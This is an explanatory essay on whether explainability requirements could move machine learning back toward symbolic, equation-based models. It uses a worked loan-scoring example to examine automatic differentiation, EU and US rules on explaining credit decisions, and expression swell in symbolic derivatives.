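# Whether demands for explainability could push machine learning back toward symbolic, equation-based formulations

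## What a return to equations would mean

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of step-by-step instructions. Developers today mostly write these systems as code, usually in Python with libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and a large system ends up holding billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. Some researchers propose that developers instead state a model as explicit equations. Software would then derive the calculus and the procedure for fitting the model to data. Whether equations are easier to explain than code depends largely on what they describe. If they are, growing demands for explanations of automated decisions could push the field back toward a style of work that engineers were already using in the 1970s.

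### A loan model, written twice

In machine learning, a model is a formula with some of its numbers left unspecified. Buchberger (2021), in *Symbolic Computation in Software Science*, describes the usual way to build one. The developer picks a class of simply structured algorithms with unspecified constants c₁ to cₙ, and collects many example inputs with the right answers. An optimisation technique then adjusts the constants, which are the model's parameters, round after round until the algorithm gives the right answer often enough. This adjustment is the model's training, and the developer tests the result on examples kept aside. Buchberger, a mathematician who founded an institute for symbolic computation in Austria, sees nothing radically new in this, because finding the best straight line through a scatter of points follows the same pattern.

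Imagine a bank that wants to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has three inputs: annual income in tens of thousands of dollars (x₁), existing debt as a fraction of annual income (x₂), and the number of missed payments in the past two years (x₃). A logistic regression, the standard simple model for yes-or-no outcomes, might come out of training like this:

z = −1.0 + 0.5x₁ − 2.0x₂ − 0.8x₃

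p = σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any score z to the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability of repayment. Training produced only four numbers. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes half that sum and has missed one payment gets a score of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31. Without the missed payment, the score would be 0 and the probability 0.5. A loan officer can see from the formula that each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 0.8.

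A neural network puts a layer of intermediate quantities, the hidden units, between the inputs and the output. With four of them, the bank's model could look like this:

h₁ = σ(0.6x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.4x₃ − 0.9)

h₂ = σ(−0.3x₁ + 2.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ − 0.5)

h₃ = σ(0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1.6x₃ + 0.3)

h₄ = σ(−0.7x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 1.1x₃ + 1.4)

p = σ(−1.1 + 2.3h₁ − 1.9h₂ + 1.2h₃ − 1.7h₄)

That makes 21 numbers. For the same applicant the network gives 0.32, almost exactly what the regression gave. But the missed payment now lowers this applicant's score by 1.29 points, while it lowers the score of someone with twice the income and the same debt ratio by only 0.57. Neither figure appears in the formula. To find them, someone has to run the formula with and without the missed payment for each applicant and subtract. The whole network is on the page, but nobody can tell from it what h₂ measures.

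Training either model requires knowing which way to move each number. The developer first chooses a loss, a single formula for how wrong the model is. For an applicant with outcome y (1 for repaid, 0 for not), the usual choice is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to all the parameters. Each derivative measures how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, and training moves the parameter a small step in the opposite direction. In the regression, the derivative for the missed-payments coefficient is (p − y)x₃. If the applicant above did repay, this equals −0.69, and with a step size of 0.1 the coefficient moves from −0.8 to about −0.73. The software repeats this over thousands of applicants.

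Machine-learning software seldom works from a derivative formula like that one. It keeps a computational graph, a network of the calculation's elementary operations in which a result that several later steps share appears only once. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule of calculus to each operation and combines the pieces into exact derivatives. Wengert, working at General Electric, set out the core of the idea in *A Simple Automatic Derivative Evaluation Program* (1964), which splits a function into elementary steps by introducing intermediate variables and computes the derivative's value without developing a formula for it. Neural-network software runs the procedure backwards from the loss, which yields the derivatives for all the parameters in one pass. This is called reverse mode, and backpropagation is an instance of it. Symbolic differentiation applies the rules of calculus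 to an expression and returns another expression, whereas automatic differentiation returns numbers. Makrynioti and Vassalos (2019), in *Declarative Data Analytics*, observe that the two look much the same to the user, who in either case gives a command that takes a function as its input.

### What the equations could describe

"Writing machine learning as equations" can refer to the method, the trained model or the derivative, and the difficulties are quite different for each.

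The method is the architecture, the training objective and the update rule, before any data have come in. For the bank's network it takes three lines:

p = σ(b + Σⱼ vⱼ σ(cⱼ + Σᵢ aⱼᵢxᵢ))

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

Here θ stands for any one of the 21 parameters and η for the step size. Researchers routinely publish new methods in about this form, then write separate code to run them. Even the largest current systems can be written compactly this way. *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025) proposes a programming language whose only kind of statement is an equation between tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of indices), and it writes out a whole transformer, the architecture behind large language models, in a dozen such equations. The word "return" therefore overstates how much the method would change, since papers still describe methods in equations, but developers gave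 up, or never had, software that takes those equations as input.

The trained model is the resulting function with all its fitted numbers in place, and strictly speaking it too is an equation. The five lines of the loan network are a closed-form expression, meaning a finite formula in familiar operations, and so is a network with a billion parameters. But people who ask for an equation want a short one whose terms mean something, and training does not tend to produce that by itself. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) argues that in general no symbolic equation captures a network that sorts inputs into classes, even when the network sorts by a quantity that does have a closed form. A loan network might in effect rank applicants by the income they would have left after paying their debts, x₁(1 − x₂), but output a distorted version of that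 quantity, because many different functions draw the same line between approval and refusal.

The derivative is what training consumes. For the weight that connects missed payments to the first hidden unit it is

∂L/∂a₁₃ = (p − y) v₁ h₁(1 − h₁) x₃

An engineer may want to inspect this expression, but an applicant would learn nothing from it about the refusal, because it describes how the bank's model would change with further training. Derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs are more useful to outsiders. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman mentions an explanation tool that highlights the pixels where an image classifier's gradient is steepest. But such a tool needs only the gradient's numerical values, which automatic differentiation computes without any formula.

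Buijsman, a philosopher, also separates two questions about these systems. The first is why a given input led to a given output, which depends on the trained model. The second is why training produced this function and not another, which depends on the training data as well as the procedure. His example is face recognition systems that worked well on light skin and much less well on dark skin because their data set consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. The equations for the method would have been the same whichever faces the developers had collected. Similarly, the three lines above are not enough for the bank's applicant or its supervisor. The applicant needs the fitted numbers to see how much her missed payment counted against her, and the supervisor needs the bank's lending records to see why the regression's coefficient came out at −0.8 and not −0.3.

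### The argument and who holds its parts

In *Interpretability, Symbolic Regression, Emulators*, Münchmeyer (2024) defines explainable AI for his physics students as methods that make the behaviour and decision-making of AI systems understandable to humans. He gives them three reasons to want it: to trust a result, to find bugs and to get scientific insight. The argument for a return to equations starts from this desire for explainability.

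1. People and institutions demand explanations of machine-learning systems.
2. Symbolic specifications, meaning descriptions in mathematical expressions that software can read and transform, help to meet the demand.
3. Automatic differentiation over symbolic models can express and train current methods at acceptable cost.
4. So pressure for explainability favours such formulations.

No single author seems to have defended this whole argument. Domingos comes closest, and others hold parts of it, often for their own reasons.

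That the demand exists is the least controversial part. Buchberger calls the "weak explanatory power" of learned models well known and traces it to training, which produces an algorithm that gives the desired answers often enough. In general, nobody can explain why, say, a particular translation network captures anything about the world that its two languages describe. He compares this with Fourier analysis, which breaks a function into a sum of simple waves. The waves correspond to overtones that a guitar string really produces when the function is a musical tone, but the sum may correspond to nothing when the function is arbitrary. *A Perspective on Symbolic Machine Learning in Physical Sciences* (Makke and Chawla, 2025) suggests that the opacity of deep networks is probably a main reason why physics has been slow to take up machine learning. Physicists want a model whose parameters have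 a physical meaning and whose structure connects with existing theory, which predictive accuracy alone does not give them. Laws that require some organisations to explain automated decisions add to the demand.

Agreement is thinner on whether symbolic specifications help, because their advocates have different objects in mind. Vertechi and Bergomi (2023), in *Machines of Finite Depth*, are concerned with the method. They complain that "neural network" no longer has a precise definition. Some libraries treat a network as a stack of ready-made layers, which restricts what a designer can try, while others accept any code that an automatic differentiation engine can process, which leaves the space of possible models without mathematical structure. Their alternative, the parametric machine, gathers all the layers into one function f that acts on the values of every unit at once. The network's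 result is then the unique h that satisfies

h = g + f(h)

where g feeds in the input and h holds all the activations, hidden ones included. One benefit they expect is that researchers could share models as precise mathematical quantities instead of as code tied to one framework. That would be a real convenience for researchers and perhaps for auditors who need to know exactly what a developer built. It would not make the 21 numbers of the loan network any easier to read, and Vertechi and Bergomi do not suggest that it would.

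Makke and Chawla focus on the trained model and classify methods by their output. Numerical machine learning produces numbers, while symbolic machine learning produces expressions that people can interpret directly. Both fit their parameters by numerical optimisation, and both can use neural networks. The main symbolic technique they recommend is symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. By their count from a database of high-energy physics literature, numerical work in the field dates back to 1972 and symbolic work only to about 2015. If the bank adopted their approach, it would get a new, shorter model and would have to test whether that model predicts repayment as well as the old one. An argument for the parametric machine is therefore not an argument for symbolic regression, or vice versa, although both could be called "symbolic".

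Domingos argues for something broader and does promise transparency. His language lets a user extract every intermediate result while a program is drawing inferences, which he says makes its reasoning "highly transparent" in contrast with language models. This is plausible for the programs he has in mind there, which reason over named objects and relations such as parenthood, but not for his dozen equations for the transformer. Those equations contain the same matrices of learned weights as a transformer in PyTorch, and a user who extracts an intermediate result from them gets an array of unnamed numbers, like h₂ but larger.

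A declarative style can even hide the mathematics from the reader. *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (2021) describes systems that separate what a model should do from how it does it. The user fills in a configuration that names the task and the layout of the data, and needs to know as little about the implementation as someone writing a database query knows about indexes. This saves labour, but the argument from explainability depends on readers being able to see the mathematics.

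The idea that software could train such models with a tolerable amount of computation looks well supported in principle. Makrynioti and Vassalos surveyed languages in which users state an analysis and leave its execution to the system. In all of them except TensorFlow, users still had to work out the gradient of their objective by hand. Makrynioti and Vassalos name symbolic or automatic differentiation as the key component missing from declarative machine learning, and suggest that combining it with optimisation algorithms would let such systems solve a large class of problems unaided. Their survey mostly sets deep learning aside, so its conclusion applies better to regressions and similar models than to transformers. Mathematical work partly fills that gap. In Domingos's tensor logic, apart from any nonlinear function applied at the end of an equation, the derivative with respect to one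 tensor on the right-hand side is the product of the others, so the gradient of a program is also a tensor logic program. For Vertechi and Bergomi's parametric machines, the backward pass is itself a machine and takes about as much computation as the forward pass. These results don't show that such systems can run at full scale, and Domingos lists an implementation written directly for graphics processors among the next steps.

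Automatic differentiation also weakens the case for equations in one respect. As *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014) explains, symbolic differentiation requires the algorithm to be written as a single expression and tends to return an unwieldy one (a problem called expression swell), while automatic differentiation works on existing code with minimal change. Developers can therefore get gradients from ordinary Python code. Easy differentiation makes equation-based systems practical, but it gives developers no reason to switch to them. That reason has to come from the explanatory benefit of equations, which is disputed.

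Domingos again comes closest to arguing that demand for explanation will move developers. He writes that new languages spread because of the "big pains" they cure, and he counts the opacity of language models among the pains that tensor logic might cure. But explainability is one of several selling points. He also lists the models' hallucinations among those pains, and he relies on compatibility with Python, use in teaching and the general growth of AI programming to help the language spread.

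### A precedent from the 1970s

Engineers had a commercial system of roughly this kind half a century ago. PROSE appeared on Control Data supercomputers in 1974, although HOPL's *PROSE*, an entry in an online history of programming languages, gives the year as 1975 and the full name as PROblem Solution Engineering. It was reputedly the first commercial language to use automatic differentiation. The user wrote a model as a subroutine of formulas and added a statement that named the unknowns, the model, a solver and the quantity to maximise or minimise. One solver, HERA, was an elaboration of Newton's method. To fit the bank's regression this way, the user would write the formulas for p and L, summed over past borrowers, and then little more than an instruction to use HERA to find the four coefficients that minimise the loss. PROSE computed the derivatives without showing them to the user,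 and could carry them through the numerical solution of differential equations, even when no formula for the result existed. One textbook problem took 25 lines in PROSE, with no loops, but had needed more than five times as much code in FORTRAN, with 14 loops.

PROSE shows that combining equations, automatic differentiation and a separate solver was workable for engineering problems long before deep learning. It is weaker evidence that this approach makes results easier to explain. PROSE was attractive because its programs were short, and when the results were easy to interpret, it was because of how the engineer had set up the problem. In a PROSE program to design an aircraft wing for maximum lift, for example, the engineer described the design with ten unknowns that she had chosen because they meant something to her. She could have entered the loan network instead, and the 21 numbers PROSE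 returned would have been as obscure as they are now.

### Equations are not rules

A return to equations would differ from a return to expert systems, the programs of hand-written rules that dominated applied AI in the 1980s. A bank of that period might have encoded its loan policy as a rule to refuse anyone with two or more missed payments whose debts exceed half their income. No part of such a rule is fitted to data, and its author can say why it is there. But it is hard to write enough of these rules. Buchberger gives the example of deciding whether an English sentence reports that two people cooperated. Someone who tries to define "cooperate" soon needs a long list of conditions, exceptions and borderline cases, which machine learning avoids by learning from examples. Equation-based machine learning keeps that advantage, but because its numbers also come from examples, it has no author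 who can say why each number is there.

The two can share a notation. Domingos observes that a logical rule is a tensor equation in which every entry is 0 or 1. The rule that x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some y who is a parent of z becomes

A(x,z) = H(Σ_y S(x,y) P(y,z))

where S and P record who is whose sister and parent, the sum counts the people y who fit, and the step function H turns any positive count into 1. Replacing H with a smooth curve makes the equation trainable by gradient, and a temperature setting then controls how strictly it reasons: at zero the program only deduces, and at higher settings similar objects borrow conclusions from one another. What still separates a hand-written rule from a trained equation is the origin of the content. A person decided that sisters of parents are aunts, while the weights of the loan network came out of the bank's records.

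## What the law asks an explanation to contain

The law requires lenders in Europe and the United States to tell applicants why they were refused, and bank supervisors expect someone inside the bank to understand its models. These duties mostly call for a short account, in ordinary words, of why one person got one result, and a bank can produce that from either of the two loan models. The case for a return to equations would be strong if the duties instead called for a model's formula, or for a model simple enough to have a readable one.

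### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Article 22, a firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the outcome. When a firm obtains people's data, Articles 13 and 14 require it to tell them about automated decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later.

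Lawyers long disagreed about whether that phrase gives anyone a right to have an individual decision explained. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), established that it does. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The agency told her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, yet this information suggested that her credit standing was very good. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and the agency appealed, claiming trade secrecy. It lost in 2019 but told CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough.

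CK went back to court, and the Viennese judges appointed an expert to determine what information the agency owed her. The expert's list was close to what an advocate of equation-based models would want. The agency should give CK the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It should also give her the scores it had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

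The CJEU instead compared the language versions of "meaningful", some of which stress usefulness and others importance or intelligibility, and decided that they complement one another. It pointed to Article 12, which requires firms to communicate concisely and in plain language. It also considered the provision's purpose, since a person can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

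The explanation must let CK understand which of her data the agency used and the "procedure and principles actually applied" to them. The court suggested that, for a credit profile like hers, the Viennese judges could accept an account of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining. If the agency's real assessment differed from the equally weighted one it had described to CK, it had to explain that difference too.

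A firm can no longer withhold information simply by claiming trade secrecy. If it considers some of the information secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A formula could be useful at this stage, since a judge or official with access to an expert may learn more from it than the applicant would.

Some lawyers read the judgment as more demanding. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) concludes that firms must provide detailed information on the data and formulas. The expert in Vienna took the same view, but the ECJ's answer contains no such requirement, and the ECJ cited official guidelines under which a firm need not disclose the full algorithm. The word "mere" leaves room for a formula with an explanation, and a regression with three inputs is hardly "complex". The bank could print its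 regression in the letter, but it would still have to explain the refusal in words.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Under the new section, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. Firms must give people information about such decisions, but the section does not prescribe a formula or any other form of explanation.

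### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds two duties, each with its own audience. Article 13, as enacted in 2024, requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to make it transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes credit assessment, so a vendor that sold the loan network to the bank would have to equip the bank's staff to interpret an output of 0.32. Of the European provisions, this comes closest to a requirement about how developers build a model, but someone can learn to interpret an output without being able to read the formula behind it.

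The other duty is to the person affected. The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) entitles her to obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so the bank would owe an explanation even if a loan officer looked at the 0.32 and refused the loan herself. Article 22 of the GDPR might not cover that case.

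*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed Article 13 and the other requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It belongs to a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so under the general rule in Article 113 it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right it grants exists only for high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk. If the right depends on those provisions, an applicant whom the bank refuses today cannot yet rely on it. Legislators also exempted systems already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that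 puts its loan model into service before December 2027 and does not significantly change the design could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely. This gives banks a reason to keep their old models, whereas the argument for a return to equations requires pressure to replace them.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American law is more precise about the reasons a lender must give, but the applicant may learn less from them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and is implemented by Regulation B. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the relevant section of the regulation as published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires a lender to tell an applicant about a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the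 principal ones. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. It therefore could not lawfully give "The model put your chance of repayment at 0.31 and we require 0.5" as its explanation, even if that accurately described its calculation.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she cannot see how it relates to her credit. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The lender also cannot just pass on the key factors behind a credit bureau's score, because those explain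 the score and not the refusal.

The commentary also describes two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one is also acceptable.

### What the refused applicant would read

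Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0. The applicant who earns $40,000 and has missed one payment scored −0.8 in the regression, so the bank refuses her. Each factor contributes its coefficient times its value to that score. Suppose also that the average income is $46,000 among people who only just pass and $60,000 among all applicants, and that both groups have an average debt ratio of 0.45 and an average of 0.4 missed payments.

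| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just pass | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2.00 | 2.30 | 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Debt ratio | −1.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.10 |
| Missed payments | −0.80 | −0.32 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.48 |

Measured against those who just pass, her main problem is the missed payment. Measured against all applicants, it is her income. Regulation B allows both comparisons, so even a model with four numbers does not settle what the first reason is. With the first comparison, the bank might write:

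> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reasons are your missed payments in the past two years and your income.

Apart from the standard notices about discrimination law and the agency that enforces it, that could be the whole explanation.

The neural network has no fixed points for each factor, so the bank would need a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has run. The bank could replace the applicant's inputs one at a time with the averages of those who just pass and record how far the score rises. Replacing the missed payments raises it by 0.83 points, income by 0.47 and the debt ratio by 0.07. If the bank uses the average income of all applicants instead, income moves to the top, as it did in the regression, with a gain of 1.35. The method is rougher here than in the regression because the inputs interact. The three gains measured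 against those who just pass add up to 1.37 points, but replacing all three inputs at once raises the score by only 1.29. The reasons still come out in the same order as in the regression, so the applicant receives the same letter.

In the EU the bank would owe her more. Using the regression, it might write:

> Our system decided on your application automatically, using your income, your debts and your missed payments over the past two years. We would have approved the loan if you had not missed a payment. Even with the missed payment, we would have approved it if you had earned about $52,000 with the same debts, or if you had owed $4,000 instead of $20,000. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision, and you can tell us why you disagree with it.

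The network's explanation would have different figures. An income of about $49,000 would have been enough, but paying off all her debts would not. The bank can calculate the regression's figures with a little algebra and find the network's by rerunning the model on altered inputs, which takes a computer a moment. The applicant doesn't need the equation in either case, and the CJEU would not regard a complex equation on its own as an explanation.

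### Model risk inside the bank

Banks also have to satisfy their supervisors, and here the experts who examine a model might want to read its equations. The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. It covers the risk that a bank will lose money or misreport its finances because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guidance recommends "effective challenge", which means that competent, independent people with enough standing to force changes should criticise a model throughout its life. It counts documentation of design choices, assumptions and data as part of sound validation, and it treats complexity as a source of risk.

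The Federal Reserve's guidance addresses the method itself more directly than the other rules do. A compact symbolic specification could help a validator see which architecture and loss the developers chose, and whether the code does what they say it does. Yet the Federal Reserve accepts that evaluating the theory behind a model will not always be practical, and offers "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as alternatives. It also acknowledges that a bank may never receive the code or methodology for a vendor's model, but still expects the bank to understand the design and monitor the results.

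The guidance also puts little pressure on banks. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not cover generative AI. Another of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, so firmer rules may follow.

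The guidance does not cover fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It might therefore not apply to a bank that went back to hand-written rules, such as refusing anyone with two missed payments and heavy debts, but it probably would apply to one that went back to equations with fitted coefficients.

### Whether a post hoc explanation is enough

The rules differ in who receives the explanation, and so in what it has to describe.

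| Rule | Who must be told | What they must be told | What it concerns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | The person affected | Which data the firm used, and how it reached the result | A single decision and, in outline, the trained model | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | How to interpret and use the output | The trained model | Applies to credit from 2 December 2027 |
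| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A single decision | Formally applicable, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |
| US Regulation B | The refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | A single decision | In force |
| US model risk guidance | The bank's own reviewers | Design, assumptions, limits and test results | The method and the trained model | Not binding |

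None of these rules expressly requires an interpretable model, one whose form people can read. Some may require one indirectly, depending on how accurate a post hoc explanation has to be, and American regulators have changed their emphasis on this more than once. In 2020 the CFPB's fair-lending office wrote in a post that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility" that could accommodate AI. The law firm Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) recounts that the bureau later added a disclaimer to that post, warning that the law does not allow lenders to use technology if they cannot give accurate reasons for the resulting decisions.

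The CFPB took the stricter view in *Circular 2022-03* (2022), which said that a lender could not defend itself by saying its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The bureau warned in an endnote that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". This is the closest any of these authorities came to telling lenders to choose a readable model. In another circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not rely on its sample checklist of reasons if those reasons did not fit the case. In its example, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of her spending would probably have to name the specific behaviour, since "purchasing history" is too broad.

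The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argue that withdrawn guidance can still be useful in litigation. Much of what the circulars required is also in Regulation B itself. Its appendix, in the copy kept by CustomsMobile, warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on the form when it isn't the real one. A lender that considers only bank references, for instance, must write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes that Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes concern discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

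American lenders therefore no longer have the bureau's explicit warning about post hoc methods, but they still have to give accurate reasons. On a lenient reading, they may choose those reasons by any sensible procedure, since the commentary accepts various methods. On a strict reading, a lender that can't check its reasons against the model may not use the model. Both readings lead to the same result for the loan network, because anyone can test its three inputs in a few minutes. They would lead to different results for a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs. For example, if a model used both an applicant's stated income and her monthly salary deposits, changing only one could make income look unimportant even though it had decided the case.

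European law leaves a similar gap. The CJEU did not prohibit post hoc explanations. It suggested that a firm could explain a credit profile by showing how different data would have changed the result, which firms can do even for a model nobody can read. A lawyer who reads the ruling more strictly could reply that an explanation must describe the principles "actually applied", which a rough approximation may not do, and that the court refused to accept complexity as an excuse. On that view, a firm that cannot explain its model accurately should replace it, possibly with a short equation.

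The more lenient reading fits the judgment better, because the court set a standard for the explanation but not for the model. That standard also applies to simple explanations. The formula Dun & Bradstreet described to CK, equal weighting, is about as simple as a scoring formula can be, but it apparently did not match the assessment that lost her the contract. A bank that fitted a short equation to its network's decisions and sent it to applicants would risk the same mismatch unless it had checked that the equation gives the network's answer for each applicant.

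## The mathematics of differentiating symbolic expressions

Demand for explanations can only bring equations back if software can train models from them, and training requires derivatives. The usual objection, that no software can differentiate formulas at the scale machine learning needs, holds for formulas written out in full. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) warn in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* that a symbolic derivative can be exponentially larger than the original expression. According to the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the derivative formula for a deep network becomes impractical. Software can mostly avoid these problems by storing the repeated parts of a formula only once, but this makes the formula harder to read.

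### Trees and graphs

Software can store an expression as a tree or as a computational graph. A tree repeats a shared subexpression everywhere it is used, whereas a graph stores it once. Laue (2019), in *On the Equivalence of Forward Mode Automatic Differentiation and Symbolic Differentiation*, gives the example sin(x₁ + x₂) · cos(x₁ + x₂), where the sum x₁ + x₂ appears twice in the tree but only once in the graph. On paper, defining t = x₁ + x₂ and writing sin t · cos t avoids the same repetition.

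That saves one addition, but the savings can grow very fast. Suppose a program squares x, then squares the result, and does this ten times in all. As a graph this takes ten multiplications:

v₀ = x, vₖ = vₖ₋₁ · vₖ₋₁ for k = 1 to 10

Each squaring doubles the number of copies of x in the written-out product, so ten squarings give 1,024 copies and thirty give more than a billion.

On the graph, the derivative needs one extra line per step, v̇ₖ = 2vₖ₋₁v̇ₖ₋₁, where the dot marks a derivative with respect to x. This adds 20 multiplications in total. On the tree, software that applies the product rule, (uv)′ = u′v + uv′, and copies every factor it needs will produce an expression with 10,240 copies of x. Most of this growth happened before differentiation. Writing out the graph as a tree turned ten operations into 1,024 copies of x, and differentiating multiplied that number by ten. Algebra software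 would shorten the result to 1,024x¹⁰²³, but few models simplify this much.

Baydin and colleagues illustrate expression swell with the logistic map, which ecologists use as a simple model of population growth. It starts from l₁ = x and repeats the step lₙ₊₁ = 4lₙ(1 − lₙ).

| n | lₙ | Derivative of lₙ | Derivative, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4x(1 − x) | −4x + 4(1 − x) | 4 − 8x |
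| 3 | 16x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)² | 16(1 − 2x)²(1 − x) − 64x(1 − 2x)(1 − x) − 16x(1 − 2x)² | 16 − 160x + 384x² − 256x³ |
| 4 | 64x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)²(1 − 8x + 8x²)² | 64(1 − 2x)²(1 − 8x + 8x²)²(1 − x) − 256x(1 − 2x)(1 − 8x + 8x²)²(1 − x) − 64x(1 − 2x)²(1 − 8x + 8x²)² + 128x(1 − 2x)²(1 − 8x + 8x²)(16x − 8)(1 − x) | 64 − 2688x + 32256x² − 168960x³ + 450560x⁴ − 638976x⁵ + 458752x⁶ − 131072x⁷ |

Simplifying shortens the last row, but nobody would recognise the map in it. With shared parts, the derivative at every stage follows from a single rule:

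l′ₙ₊₁ = 4(1 − 2lₙ)l′ₙ

For x = 0.2, the first three values of the map are 0.2, 0.64 and 0.9216, and the four derivatives are 1, 2.4, −2.688 and 9.066. Putting 0.2 into the long formula in the bottom row also gives 9.066. A fifth stage would add one line to this calculation and double the degree of the polynomial.

### Laue's equivalence argument

The rule for l′ is an instance of forward mode, the form of automatic differentiation that works through the graph from the inputs to the output. The software sets the derivative to 1 at the input of interest and to 0 at every other input. At each operation it then computes

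v̇ᵢ = Σⱼ (∂vᵢ/∂vⱼ) v̇ⱼ

where the sum runs over the values vⱼ that feed directly into vᵢ. An elementary operation has one or two of these. With one, as in a sine, Laue observes, the formula is the ordinary chain rule. With two, it gives the school rules for sums and products. Forward mode therefore applies the same rules as symbolic differentiation, one operation at a time.

Laue attributes the apparent difference between the two techniques to bookkeeping alone. The product rule uses the factors u and v again, and software can copy them, point to the originals or name them. When the same subexpression appears twice, as in u + u, the software can either differentiate it again or reuse the earlier result. A symbolic system that points to or names the factors and reuses earlier results performs exactly the same operations as forward mode. If it copies the factors instead, the derivative of a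 tree with n nodes is still no larger than a constant multiple of n². Exponential growth can come only from expanding a graph into a tree, which is a separate step from differentiation.

Laue's argument is mathematically convincing, but it wrongly assumes that software will store pointers to repeated expressions rather than copies. Zhu, Sabharwal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Symbolic Computation via Hash Consing*, found that JuliaSymbolics, a toolkit built for high performance, was storing duplicates. They changed it to look up each new expression in a table and reuse any identical one. On a model of immune-cell signalling with 1,122 differential equations, this made computing the symbolic derivatives about 3.2 times faster and halved the memory used. On a model of steam with fewer repeated parts, the same step became slightly slower and used about 2.5 times as much memory, although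 the finished code ran 20 to 100 times faster. Expression swell was still a practical problem in 2025, but developers had a remedy for much of it.

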